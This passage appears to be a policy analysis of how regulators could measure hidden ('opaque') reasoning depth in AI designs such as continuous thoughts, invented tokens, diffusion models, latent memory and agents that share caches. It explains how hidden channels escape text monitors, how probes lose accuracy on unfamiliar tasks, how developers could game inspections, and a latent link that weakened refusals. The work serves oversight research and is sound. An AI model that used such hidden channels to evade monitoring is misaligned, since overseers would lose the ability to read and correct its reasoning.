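Inspectors would also need to check the software that runs the model. The same weights work with the feedback off, scoring 68.1% on GSM8K, and switching it on takes only a small change to the code. A developer could submit the model for approval with the feedback off and then deploy it with the feedback on.

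However, this model may use much less depth than its architecture allows. To avoid training one token at a time, Wang and colleagues ran the model over the whole text two or three times. Each run gave every position the vector that the previous run had produced at the position before it. After three runs, the vectors had mostly stopped changing. The researchers then tested four maths solutions, averaging 420 tokens, that the model had written with vector feedback. Three parallel runs over the finished text reproduced the model's most likely next token at 99.88% of positions.

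A circuit for three runs is three times as deep as one forward pass, not 420 times. Redwood Research lets a circuit stand in for a model if the replacement does not materially change the outputs, so a developer could argue that this model is only about three passes deep. The argument is somewhat persuasive, although Redwood lists full-bandwidth transformers among the designs that greatly increase depth. The evidence covers four solutions from a small model, and nobody could have known the result before training. Reinforcement learning might also teach a later model to use the channel over longer stretches, and three runs would then not be enough.

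Researchers are already increasing how much information a model passes from one token to the next. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* describes a design that feeds back only the final vector from the previous token. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes one that also feeds back the outputs of individual parts of the layers.

### Mixtures of ordinary tokens

*Soft Thinking* (2025) changes only the step where a model would normally pick a token, and requires no retraining. Suppose the model gives "add" a probability of 60% and "subtract" 40%. An ordinary system picks one of them and feeds it back into the model. Soft Thinking instead feeds in a blend, 0.6 times the vector for "add" plus 0.4 times the vector for "subtract". The paper reports better accuracy with shorter reasoning, and attributes this to the blend letting the model follow several lines of thought at once.

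Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), however, found in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* that models scored lower with blended tokens than with ordinary sampling. They tested three open models with 32 billion parameters on eight sets of maths, science and programming problems. The models' average scores were 72.1%, 80.1% and 79.2% with blended tokens, and 78.5%, 82.4% and 83.0% with ordinary sampling.

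To find out why, Wu and colleagues examined nearly a million reasoning steps from one of the models on competition maths. They compared what the model predicted next after the blend, after the most likely token alone and after the second most likely token alone. The predictions after the blend and the most likely token were nearly identical, while those after the second token were often completely different. In another test, they fixed the blend at 60% of one token and 40% of the other. Signs of both tokens appeared in the first two or three layers, and then those of the weaker one faded.

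A reader who saw only the leading token at each step would miss little of these models' reasoning. This supports Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who count such blends of tokens as readable. Redwood Research's definition does not count them as readable, so it greatly overstates how much hidden reasoning these models did.

Redwood's stricter ruling makes more sense once developers train models to use the blends. Wu and colleagues report that adding some randomness to the mixture raised scores above those of ordinary chain of thought. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to blended tokens. This could reward a model for using the weaker tokens, so findings from models that weren't trained to use blends may not apply. A rule could count blends as readable only in models that have had no such training. Inspectors could then repeat the comparison on the finished model by replacing every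 blend with its leading token and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Invented tokens

In abstract CoT, the model reasons in discrete tokens from a new vocabulary with no human meaning. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes how a model can learn to use such a vocabulary. At first, the model sees a written solution, proposes a string of the new tokens to go with it, and is then trained on that string. Later, it learns to produce such strings from the question alone. The tokens aren't tied to particular words, so they take on whatever meanings are useful in training.

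Invented tokens work like an ordinary chain of thought, except that people cannot read them. Under Redwood Research's definition, 1,000 of them therefore give the reference model a depth of 5.16 million.

Redwood's ruling fits the danger better here than a limit on bits per step, which would miss these tokens.

Invented tokens might still be easier to decipher than continuous thoughts, because an analyst could list the symbols, record where each appears, and swap one for another to see what changes. A developer who wanted an exemption should have to show that these methods work before training a large model to depend on invented tokens.

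### Filler tokens and skipped steps

A model that writes filler tokens, such as a row of dots, before answering is clearly doing something that people can't read in the dots. But if the software supplies the same dot every time, the dot carries no result from one pass to the next. The longest path still goes up through the layers only once, so the reference model stays at 5,160 even with 1,000 dots.

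Hao and colleagues cite two earlier studies of such tokens. Goyal and colleagues inserted a trainable pause token at random places in a model's training text and found improvements on a range of tasks. Pfau and colleagues found that filler dots helped on problems that split into many parallel parts, but noted that such tokens do not extend what a model can compute in the way a chain of thought does. In Hao and colleagues' own tests on GSM8K, pause tokens helped only with staged training, when they added 2.5 percentage points.

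The exemption should cover only tokens that the model does not choose. If a model could pick between a dot and a dash, each choice would carry one bit of information back to the bottom layer, and a long row of dots and dashes could serve as a private code.

Training a model to skip written steps is harder to judge. Deng and colleagues (2024) train a model on written solutions and gradually delete the steps, starting from the first, until only the answer is left. The model learns to do in its layers the steps it used to write out. It scored 30.0% on GSM8K, compared with 16.5% for a model trained on answers alone. Redwood Research says that depth is unchanged, because the method adds no layers or new tokens. However, the method leaves an overseer with less written reasoning to read.

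The depth limit still restricts how much written reasoning a model can move into its layers. Hao and colleagues trained a series of models to skip more and more of the early steps, and accuracy fell quickly. It fell much less when they replaced each skipped step with two continuous thoughts. The layers could do some of the skipped work, but the rest needed the extra depth that continuous thoughts provide. A larger model would have more layers for this work, so a developer could make the chain of thought much less informative without coming near a depth limit. To catch this, a rule would have to test what the model can do when it writes nothing.

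### Where the definitions disagree

The table gives the depth of the reference model after 1,000 steps of each kind, under three definitions of "readable". In the last column, anything counts as readable unless training backpropagates through it.

| Design | Redwood Research | Google DeepMind's training test | Ban on backpropagation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous thoughts, trained as in COCONUT | 5.16 million | Probably 5.16 million | 5.16 million |
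| Text with full-bandwidth feedback | 5.16 million | Probably 5.16 million | 5.16 million |
| Blended tokens, no extra training | 5.16 million | 5,160 | 5,160 |
| Invented tokens | 5.16 million | Probably 5.16 million | 5,160 |
| Fixed filler tokens | 5,160 | 5,160 | 5,160 |
| Skipped steps | 5,160 | 5,160 | 5,160 |

The last column has the most serious errors. It misses invented tokens, and a developer could probably get full-bandwidth feedback past it too. Wang and colleagues let corrections flow back through the hidden vectors because this improved performance, so a developer could block the corrections and accept a somewhat weaker model whose vectors still carry hidden results from step to step.

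Redwood's column has one doubtful entry, for mixed tokens that a model has never been trained to use. A halt over these tokens would stop a model that was reasoning more or less in text, but the developer could easily fix this by going back to ordinary sampling, without retraining. Wrongly approving invented tokens would be harder to undo, because the model would have learned to depend on them.

### Can monitors read continuous thoughts?

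All these rulings assume that oversight is harder when a model reasons outside text. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov tested that assumption in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (August 2026). They concluded that monitorability depended more on the task, and on access to the model's internals, than on whether the reasoning was written or latent.

They used versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. One version reasoned in text, one answered directly, and two used continuous thoughts, one trained with CODI and the other with SIM-CoT. Both methods teach the model from written solutions, and SIM-CoT also trains a decoder to turn each thought back into a written step. On GSM8K, the text version solved 61.9% of problems, the two latent versions about 56% and the direct version 25.5%.

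The researchers then added a correct hint to each question, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". A monitor had to detect when the model relied on the hint, meaning that the model gave the hinted answer but would have answered differently without the hint. To get enough cases, the researchers trained all the models to use hints.

The scores below are averages of AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random case of reliance above a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The text monitors are language models trained on examples of hint use. They read the latent models' thoughts through the logit lens. The probes are small classifiers trained on the model's internal values at the answer. SVAMP is a set of maths questions and SIQA is a set of everyday-reasoning questions, and the monitors had not seen either in training.

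| Model | Monitor | GSM8K | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Text | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Direct answer | Probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | Text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Text | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Text | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
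| SIM-CoT | Probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On the familiar maths problems, the latent models were nearly as easy to monitor as the one that wrote out its reasoning. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, they were easier to monitor from text. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to how often the reasoning contradicts the answer. In the written maths, the final answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of cases of reliance and 4% of other cases. On ECQA, where a model can find plausible support for almost any answer, the figures were 26% and 7%. SIM-CoT's decoder was little help, and on ECQA its output collapsed into a repeated pattern beginning with "People".

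These results show that continuous thoughts need not be opaque to someone with access to the model's internals. They are much weaker evidence about hidden planning. A text monitor scored 0.87 on GSM8K even for the model that did no written or latent reasoning, so most of the signal did not come from reading any reasoning. Because the hints were correct and the models usually followed them, the cases of reliance were generally questions the model would have got wrong without the hint. A monitor may have done well mainly by recognising questions that were too hard for the model.

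The probe's results on unfamiliar questions also weaken the main conclusion. Moving from ECQA to SIQA lowered its score by 0.05 for written reasoning, but by 0.17 for CODI and 0.25 for SIM-CoT, which left the SIM-CoT probe close to chance. Overseers looking for sabotage would usually face unfamiliar cases and have few genuine examples to train a monitor on. Ferreira and colleagues caution that they studied only one small model and one induced behaviour, and that training a model against a probe might teach it to evade the probe.

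Results from small models are better evidence that a hidden channel can work than that it will stay harmless. COCONUT's thoughts helped GPT-2 with arithmetic, and full-bandwidth feedback helped a model with 1 billion parameters, so a larger model could plausibly benefit too. We have much less reason to assume that a frontier model's vectors would settle after three passes, or that a simple probe would still work on them. A more informative experiment would use tasks that a model can solve only with hundreds of hidden steps, each depending on earlier ones, and would give the monitor no examples of the behaviour it had to catch.

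## Do diffusion language models cross the line?

A diffusion language model drafts a whole passage at once and improves it over a series of steps, instead of adding one token at a time from left to right. Each step runs the draft through all the model's layers, and the result becomes the input for the next step. The depth of the process therefore depends on what passes from one draft to the next. Some designs pass only tokens. Designs that pass vectors, with or without tokens, raise the same problem as continuous thoughts.

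### How a diffusion model writes

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that starts from an answer made entirely of masks, or blanks. At each step, the model predicts a token for every mask. The software keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities, masks the rest again, and runs the model on the partly filled answer. The operator sets the answer's length and the number of steps. With 1,024 tokens and 64 steps, the model fills in an average of 16 tokens per step.

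LLaDA learned to do this by predicting randomly hidden tokens in existing text. Its attention runs in both directions, so a word near the start of an answer can depend on one near the end.

A developer can also convert an ordinary model into a diffusion model. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dream 7B*, starting from the weights of Qwen2.5 7B. The new model, Dream, was slightly worse than Qwen2.5 on some general tests but much better at puzzles that require planning. It scored 81.0 on Sudoku, against 21.0 for Qwen2.5, and 17.8 on a trip-planning test, against 3.6. These are small models and narrow tasks, but a rule against latent reasoning exists largely because of hidden planning, so an architecture that seems to help with planning deserves attention.

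Diffusion models have mostly trailed the best ordinary ones. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), which presents a successor to LLaDA, acknowledges that LLaDA remained behind Qwen2.5. But Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*, so it is no longer limited to small experiments.

### What passes from one step to the next

LLaDA and Dream pass on only tokens and masks. When the software masks a guess again, the next step has no record of it.

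Plaid, the model introduced in Gulrajani and Hashimoto's *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models* (2023), works almost entirely in vectors. It represents each token by a short list of numbers (16 in the experiments) and trains a network to remove random noise from these lists. To write, Plaid starts with pure noise at every position, removes some of it at each step, and picks the tokens only at the end. Each step receives the noisy vectors and the network's previous estimate of the clean ones, which is a blend of token vectors. An inspector could print the most likely token at every position, but the model passes the vectors, not those tokens, to the next step.

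Plaid needed about 64 times as much training computation as an ordinary model to predict text equally well, and token-based methods largely replaced the approach. But *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) describes a flurry of new work on the approach, and *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) reports that an updated Plaid scales about as well as token-based diffusion.

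Some models combine masked tokens with continuous vectors. *Continuously Augmented Discrete Diffusion model for Categorical Generative Modeling* (Zheng, Gong and colleagues, 2025) presents CADD, a design from Apple that adds a noisy vector at each masked position. Unlike a plain mask, which is the same whatever word the model was about to choose, the vector can represent two plausible words until the surrounding text shows which one fits. CADD needs no special architecture, and developers can fine-tune existing masked models to use it. Officials might therefore approve a token-only model that could later gain a hidden channel through a modest amount of retraining.

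Google's DiffusionGemma also has such a channel. It writes on a "canvas" of 256 tokens, which starts as random tokens instead of masks, and it can revise any of them at any step. Alongside the canvas, it passes one vector per position, which is an average of the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities the model has just given them. These vectors closely resemble the blends in Soft Thinking. When a canvas is finished, the software adds its text to the prompt and starts a new canvas with the extra vectors set to zero.

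### The depth of 64 steps

Suppose a developer turns the 60-layer reference model into a diffusion model that takes 64 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if every intermediate token counts as readable, the process is no deeper than a single step, because there is only one pass through the layers between readable points. The depth is then 5,160. If none of the intermediate tokens count as readable, the longest hidden path runs through all 64 steps, and the depth is 64 × 5,160 = 330,240.

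Redwood Research counts drafts made only of tokens as readable, but not noisy embeddings or extra vectors.

| What passes between steps | Examples | Depth after 64 steps, by Redwood's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and masks only | LLaDA, Dream | 5,160 |
| Vectors only | Plaid | 330,240 |
| Tokens and extra vectors | CADD, DiffusionGemma | 330,240 |

Redwood adds that most recent diffusion models belong to the deeper kinds.

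The larger figure is still only about a fifteenth of the depth of 1,000 continuous thoughts, and it doesn't necessarily grow with the length of the answer. In DiffusionGemma, only finished text carries over from one canvas to the next, so each hidden path ends when its canvas is finished. A developer could lengthen the path by using larger canvases and more steps. Since the number of steps is often a setting, like the loop count of a looped transformer, a rule would have to use the highest number of steps at which the model still improves.

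Multiplying by the number of steps may overstate how much reasoning a model does. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that when the underlying network is a certain kind of shallow circuit, a diffusion model has only constant computation depth, even after thousands of steps. It cites experiments in which extra steps stopped helping. An inspector could not determine how shallow a particular model is from this argument alone, because it is theoretical and concerns a class of models.

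A developer could also reduce the number of steps. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) describes models of Plaid's type that need only one or a few steps after further training. With one step, the reference model would return to 5,160. Redwood would accept that figure for the retrained model, but not as evidence that the original was shallow.

A rule that named diffusion models would be as crude as one that named recurrent models. The two families also overlap. *Efficient Parallel Samplers for Recurrent-Depth Models* (2025) uses their similarities to run looped recurrent models with a sampling method adapted from diffusion.

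### Drafts made of words may explain nothing

The low figure for LLaDA and Dream depends on treating a half-finished draft as a written chain of thought. Both groups that developed the depth measure doubt that the two are equivalent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that a text diffusion model could lose the explanations that an ordinary chain of thought usually contains, even if its opaque serial depth stayed about the same.

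Someone watching Dream fill in a Sudoku grid could see which squares it completed first, but not why it chose each digit. If the model had written out its deductions instead, a reader could check each one.

Redwood Research expects diffusion models to reason much less legibly than ordinary language models. Diffusion models make changes throughout the passage at once, the intermediate states are likely to look garbled, and heavy reinforcement learning could make this worse. Redwood says it might be reasonable to count even token-only diffusion as deep, although its own definition does not.

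The concern applies more to some token-only models than to others. Zheng and colleagues observe that a standard masked model cannot change a token after filling it in, so every token that one step passes to the next survives in the finished text. A monitor that reads only that text sees all of these tokens but not the order in which they appeared, which the developer can record. Newer variants can mask or edit tokens they have already written, so they can use a word as working memory and then erase it.

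Engels and colleagues observed DiffusionGemma doing this. They asked it to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" wherever a number would end in 3. In some successful runs, the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and replaced it with "Gold" once those terms had settled. The 3 was a readable token, but it appeared only in the drafts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an ordinary model, could not do the task without a chain of thought.

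The drafts can also show the model revising an answer based on reasoning that appears after it in the text. DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told to answer before explaining. It first settled on 9, then worked through the squares further down the canvas and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. A monitor with only the finished text would see an answer followed by its justification, and could not tell which the model had worked out first.

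### What the tests on DiffusionGemma found

Engels and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether DiffusionGemma's extra vectors hid much reasoning. They began by comparing its depth with the calculator's figure of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model on which it is based:

- DiffusionGemma had a depth of 608,016 if nothing between steps counted as readable and the model took its maximum of 48 steps, or 28.6 times as much.
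- If everything between steps counted as readable, its depth was 23,571, or 1.1 times as much.

In practice, DiffusionGemma stops after 12 to 16 steps. The two DiffusionGemma figures imply that each extra step adds 12,435 to the depth, so 16 steps would have a depth of about 210,000, ten times that of Gemma 4. The ratios are probably too low, because sorting the full context inflates Gemma 4's figure, while a DiffusionGemma step sorts only the canvas. Without the sorting, 48 steps would probably be closer to 48 times as deep as one pass of Gemma 4.

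The researchers then tried to reduce the vectors to something people could read. At each position, they kept only the tokens that the model gave a probability of at least 3%, of which there can be at most 33, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. Keeping only the eight most likely tokens worked equally well. The model's performance on these tasks did not seem to depend on anything else in the vectors.

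They also checked what the remaining tokens were, using 800 prompts from real conversations. Even at the first steps, more than 85% of the tokens above the 3% threshold matched the final text, or were close to it in meaning, within ten places of their position. Most of the channel therefore seems to carry guesses about the wording. The test is fairly lenient, since a common word could match something within ten places by chance. It also leaves up to 15% of the early tokens unexplained, and the researchers acknowledge that these might matter for monitoring.

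The last test measured monitorability. Other language models read the full responses of DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 and tried to detect, for example, whether a hint in the prompt had influenced the answer. The two models were about equally easy to monitor, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought. However, six of the twelve sets of tests allowed no comparison, mostly because at least one of the models hardly reacted to the change in the prompt. The responses ran over many canvases, and between canvases DiffusionGemma works like an ordinary model. Reasoning inside a single canvas could be harder to monitor, but the researchers did not test this separately.

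Their summary post, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, distinguishes understanding the snapshots from understanding how the model gets from one to the next. DiffusionGemma did well on the first, but the researchers still consider its algorithms less transparent than those of ordinary models.

Redwood Research welcomes this kind of work but doubts that it can fully replace a written chain of thought. Redwood also predicts that it will become less effective as models grow, but offers no experiment to support this. Engels and colleagues are also cautious about future models, because their results depend on details of DiffusionGemma's design and training. Averaging token vectors pushes the hidden channel towards recognisable words, but a different design, or a large amount of reinforcement learning aimed at correct answers, could remove that tendency.

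If officials apply the rule before training, they should therefore count DiffusionGemma as deep until its developer shows otherwise. The tests require a finished model, and a good result for one model is weak evidence about the next. But if the model performs just as well in the tests without most of the information in its vectors, a developer may be able to comply by narrowing the channel further, perhaps to tokens alone, without losing much performance.

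Restricting the model to passing tokens would help only if someone read the drafts. A monitor that reviewed 16 drafts of every 256-token canvas would read 4,096 tokens for each 256 in the answer, and more if it also looked at the model's alternative guesses. Engels and colleagues list this extra reading as a limitation of their approach.

### Limiting how many tokens a pass may write

Redwood Research considers a simpler remedy, treating a draft as readable only if each pass writes few tokens. It suggests that a sentence per pass would be fine and 10,000 tokens would be concerning. Diffusion models would then have to work more like ordinary ones to count as shallow. Redwood thinks the change might have little downside, but left it out of its main definition because it did not expect the limit to make much difference.

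Whether a diffusion model meets the limit depends on which tokens officials count. LLaDA guesses every masked token at every step but discards most of those guesses before the next step. If only the tokens it keeps count, the 1,024-token answer in 64 steps averages 16 tokens per pass and would meet a limit of 30. If every guess counts, almost no diffusion model could comply. Counting only the kept tokens is fairer, because discarded guesses cannot carry information forward. For a model that can revise its draft, officials would have to count every token it could have changed, which for DiffusionGemma means all 256.

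Even on the fairer count, a limit would take away much of diffusion's speed, which is the reason to use it. A limit of 30 would force a model to take at least 35 passes to write 1,024 tokens, though some could write them in far fewer. Ye and colleagues mention Mercury Coder, a commercial diffusion model whose main attraction is fast code generation. The rule would affect few leading systems today, since nearly all write one token at a time, but it would discourage a legitimate line of research.

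A limit on output length could also penalise harmless designs. An outright ban on long outputs would forbid a model that writes a complete program in one pass, even though it has no hidden series of drafts. Redwood's version would allow that model, because breaking the limit only makes the intermediate text count as unreadable, and a single-pass model has no intermediate text. But Redwood's version would still be too strict on DiffusionGemma. Its finished canvases of 256 tokens would no longer count as readable points, so the rule would treat the path from one canvas to the next as hidden, even though people can read the text on those canvases as easily as any other.

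A narrower limit would apply only to drafts that the model can still revise, not to finished blocks of text. Standard masked models could then write at any speed, because they never erase what they have written. Models that rewrite long drafts would count as deep unless the developer kept every draft and showed that a monitor could follow the reasoning in them. This would cover the case of the vanishing 3, which a depth limit alone would miss in a token-only model.

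## How should memory, shared caches and weight updates during use be counted?

In DiffusionGemma, each hidden path ends when the model finishes a canvas of text. Other systems keep hidden state much longer. Some could store activations for later sessions, change their own weights as they read, or pass internal values to other models. The depth of such a system depends on how much of its activity officials count as one computation.

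### Where the measured system ends

Suppose the 60-layer reference model works as an agent on a 50-session project and saves something at the end of each session for the next. The table compares saving plain-text notes with saving activations from the top layer and feeding them back in at the bottom.

| What officials measure | Depth with text notes | Depth with saved activations |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | 5,160 | 5,160 |
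| One session | 5,160 | 5,160 |
| One agent over 50 sessions | 5,160 | 258,000 |
| That agent, then a second that inherits its memory for 50 more sessions | 5,160 | 516,000 |

If memory is stored as text notes, the boundary between sessions hardly matters, because every note is a readable point. Redwood Research treats text messages between agents, and the summaries agents write when their context fills up, the same way. If memory is stored as saved activations, a developer could measure each session separately, treat the memory as one more input, and report 5,160 every time.

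Redwood's definition prevents this by counting an agent and its stored memories as one system. But the definition excludes outside computers, so a rule would have to specify that a disk holding the model's activations is part of the system, even if another company owns it.

### Memory tokens

*Recurrent Memory Transformer* (Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev, 2022) describes a way to give a model an opaque memory without changing its layers. A long text is split into segments, and a few memory tokens, which are vectors with no word attached, are placed at both ends of each segment. The model reads the tokens at the start to get information from earlier segments. The tokens at the end can draw on everything in the current segment, and their top-layer vectors become the memory tokens for the next one.

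The paper compares this with Transformer-XL, an older design that caches each layer's values from the previous segment. Information in that cache can only move up through the layers, as in an ordinary KV cache, so the number of layers limits how far back it can reach. Memory tokens don't have this limit. As a 360-token copying task was split into more segments, the model with memory tokens kept solving it perfectly, while Transformer-XL eventually did no better than a model without memory.

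*Scaling Transformer to 1M tokens and beyond with RMT* (2023) reports that a model of this kind could store and detect facts across two million tokens. With segments of 500 tokens, that would take 4,000 handovers. The result is good evidence that the channel can preserve information over many handovers. It is weak evidence that a model can reason through the channel, because keeping a fact is much easier than developing a plan.

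In some of the copying experiments, Bulatov and colleagues did not backpropagate between segments during training, and the model still learned to use its memory. A definition that only banned such backpropagation would count those memory vectors as readable.

### Why a rewritten memory has no fixed depth

The number of layers, the width and the length of the text determine the depth of one pass through a model, but they don't limit how many passes a stored vector can make. If a model reads a vector from memory, processes it and writes the result back, the next read starts from that result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that those three quantities can't bound the total depth. Counting writes to the memory would give a bound, but they expect it to be too high to reassure anyone. An agent that rewrote its memory once a minute for a year could reach a depth of 2.7 billion.

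The figure of 258,000 for 50 read-and-write cycles is 50 × 5,160. The length of each session doesn't affect it, because a hidden path can pass through the layers only once per session, even if the agent writes 100,000 tokens between reading its memory and updating it. Fifty continuous thoughts would reach the same depth, and a model could finish them in moments.

The depth depends on which layers the memory connects. If the system saves values from layer 40 and returns them at layer 10, each cycle repeats only 30 layers, and 50 cycles add about 129,000 to the depth. If the values return to the layer they came from, the memory works like a KV cache and the depth stays near 5,160.

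A memory can also be unreadable without growing deeper. *Memorilla* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns each document into a vector once and stores the vector. For each question, a small trained network condenses the whole store into 16 vectors, which a language model reads alongside the question. The system scored 84.3% on a test of checking claims against a knowledge base, compared with 80.4% when the model read all the documents as text.

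People can't read the 16 vectors, but the system never writes them back into the store. Even when an agent used the system to explore a text-based game, each new entry came from the text of the agent's latest turn. The longest hidden path therefore runs once through the document encoder, the small network and the language model. If the encoder and the language model were both as deep as the reference model, that path would total a little over 10,320, however long the agent played.

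A depth limit would rightly distinguish this from a store that a model keeps rewriting. Researchers are working on such stores too. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) covers designs that keep their stored vectors when the context is cleared and learn what to update.

### Learning while reading

A model can also keep hidden state in its weights. The simplest method is dynamic evaluation. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017) had a model predict a short segment of text, measured its error, and used backpropagation to adjust the weights before the next segment. On a standard set of newspaper text, this lowered the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between) from 57.7 to 51.1. The same method can update the weights after each segment a model writes.

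Each update starts from the error at the model's output and changes weights in the layers below, so what the upper layers computed for one segment affects how the lower layers process the next. Because this information reaches the lower layers without passing through a token, Redwood Research counts updates during use towards depth. It considers them much less worrying than continuous thoughts, however, and would accept a definition that treated simple updates more leniently. Ordinary training does not teach a model to store useful thoughts in its updates.

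Meta-learned test-time training trains a model to predict well after its weights are updated during use. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) does this with two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a text and updates its weights as in dynamic evaluation. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights to improve the model's predictions after those updates, which requires backpropagating through the updates, or taking "gradients of gradients".

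The largest model had 3 billion parameters. Its attention covered only the last 8,000 tokens, so it could retain older text only in its weights. With texts of 128,000 tokens, it still predicted the next word slightly better than a model with full attention, and ran 2.7 times as fast. But the weights seem to keep the gist of a text and lose its details. When asked to retrieve a pass-key from a text of that length, the model succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention.

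The method updates the weights about once every 1,024 tokens, and only in the top quarter of the layers, which would be 15 layers in the reference model. Each update requires a forward and a backward pass through those layers, adding a depth of about 2 × 15 × 86 = 2,580 if both passes are equally deep. Reading 131,072 tokens takes 128 updates, which add a depth of roughly 330,000. The model also updates on its own writing, but a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens would trigger only nine or ten updates, whereas 10,000 continuous thoughts would require 10,000 passes through the whole model.

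These figures fit Redwood's view that a scaled-up version could become about as dangerous as opaque recurrence that runs only periodically and for a limited number of steps. Tandon and colleagues tested how well their model predicts text, so nobody yet knows whether it would learn to reason through its updates if training rewarded it for solving long problems.

A blanket ban on weight updates during use would be hard to define, because the same calculation can be described as a weight update or as a hidden state. Tandon and colleagues explain that one form of test-time training, in which each layer learns to associate pairs of vectors, becomes DeltaNet when the part that learns is linear. Kimi-K3 uses layers of that type, and their steps merge into a fairly shallow circuit. The circuit's depth is the same under either description.

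A rule that officials apply before training should count meta-learned updates in full. It could exempt simple updates if the developer never trains the model with them switched on. Otherwise, reinforcement learning could reward a model whose updates happened to help it later, even if training doesn't backpropagate through them.

### Training between uses

Training a language model involves a huge number of weight updates, each dependent on the ones before. If those updates counted, every model would have enormous opaque depth and the measure would be useless. Redwood Research therefore treats training, including training that continues after release, as an outside process that the AI company runs on the model. It also allows models to help change weights, for instance by writing training code, as long as text comes between the model's reasoning and the change.

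The difficulty is deciding when one use ends and the next begins. *Mind the Gap* (2021) applied dynamic evaluation to a stream of documents, so the weights used for each document had already been updated on the earlier ones. This is learning during use if the stream is one task, but training between uses if each document is a separate task.

A developer could exploit that ambiguity. Suppose the agent with the 50-session project has its own copy of the weights, and the developer trains that copy every night on the day's transcript. If this training counts as outside the system, the depth remains 5,160. If the developer made the same update without closing the session, the agent would gain the same hidden state, but the update would add up to two trips through the layers, or about 10,320.

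Redwood's own wording lifts the exclusion when updates are used to pass information between forward passes. The exclusion makes sense when a company trains one shared model on the work of many users, since little of any one agent's unfinished reasoning is likely to survive in a usable form. It is much harder to justify when updates from one agent's work are applied to that agent while it is still on the same job. A rule should count those updates whether or not the session has formally ended.

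### Agents that share activations or caches

According to *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026), deployed systems of cooperating agents exchange information only as text. In research systems, agents also exchange internal values, and how this affects depth again depends on where those values enter.

The agents in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) send each other their last hidden states. If these enter at the next agent's first layer, every handover adds a whole model's depth, so a chain of four reference models reaches a depth of 20,640. *Agent Primitives* (2026) joins one agent's KV cache to another's layer by layer, so layer 30 of the second agent reads what layer 30 of the first stored. Information still moves only upwards through the layers, so the longest path would end at layer 60 even if the agents read each other's caches thousands of times.

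Suppose 1,024 copies of the reference model, each with a full context, pool their caches this way. Together they hold 134 million (2^27) tokens. The approximate formula gives 60 × (52 + 27 + 17) = 5,760, only 12% more than for one agent alone.

Some shared caches contain continuous thoughts as well as processed text. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), each agent reasons in continuous thoughts and passes on a cache that includes them. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses this arrangement with four agents, and only the last writes text. If the first three took 40 latent steps each, the chain would be about 120 passes deep, or roughly 620,000 for the reference model. Nearly all of that depth comes from the latent steps rather than the handovers.

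An inspector could tell the two kinds of cache apart by asking whether the developer can rebuild the cache from readable text. If so, the second agent has in effect read the first agent's transcript, and an overseer can read it too. That is somewhat reassuring with two agents, but with 1,024 the overseer would have 134 million tokens to read and no messages showing which parts mattered to which agent.

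It is unclear how strongly developers will want these channels. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reports that passing caches between different models beat passing text in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair when the receiving agent lacked the sender's context. But *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* cites a controlled study in which latent messages matched but never outperformed text, and an audit that found agents can appear to communicate while the channel carries little information.

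Latent channels between agents may also weaken existing safeguards. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that the probability that an agent began its reply to a harmful request with a refusal was 0.84 when agents communicated in text and 0.29 when they used a latent link, even though the link was trained only on harmless data.

### Maximum opaque computation

Redwood Research acknowledges that agents could share parts of their caches in worrying ways with only a small increase in depth. It has therefore suggested a second measure, the maximum amount of computation inside any opaque system, meaning one or more models that interact without going through readable tokens. This measure counts every arithmetic operation, including those done in parallel.

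For the 1,024 agents with pooled caches, this total is at least 1,024 times that of a single agent, while depth rises by 12%. The extra computation lets the agents combine what they have seen and examine many options at once, without leaving messages for a monitor to check, but it doesn't let them carry out a longer series of dependent steps.

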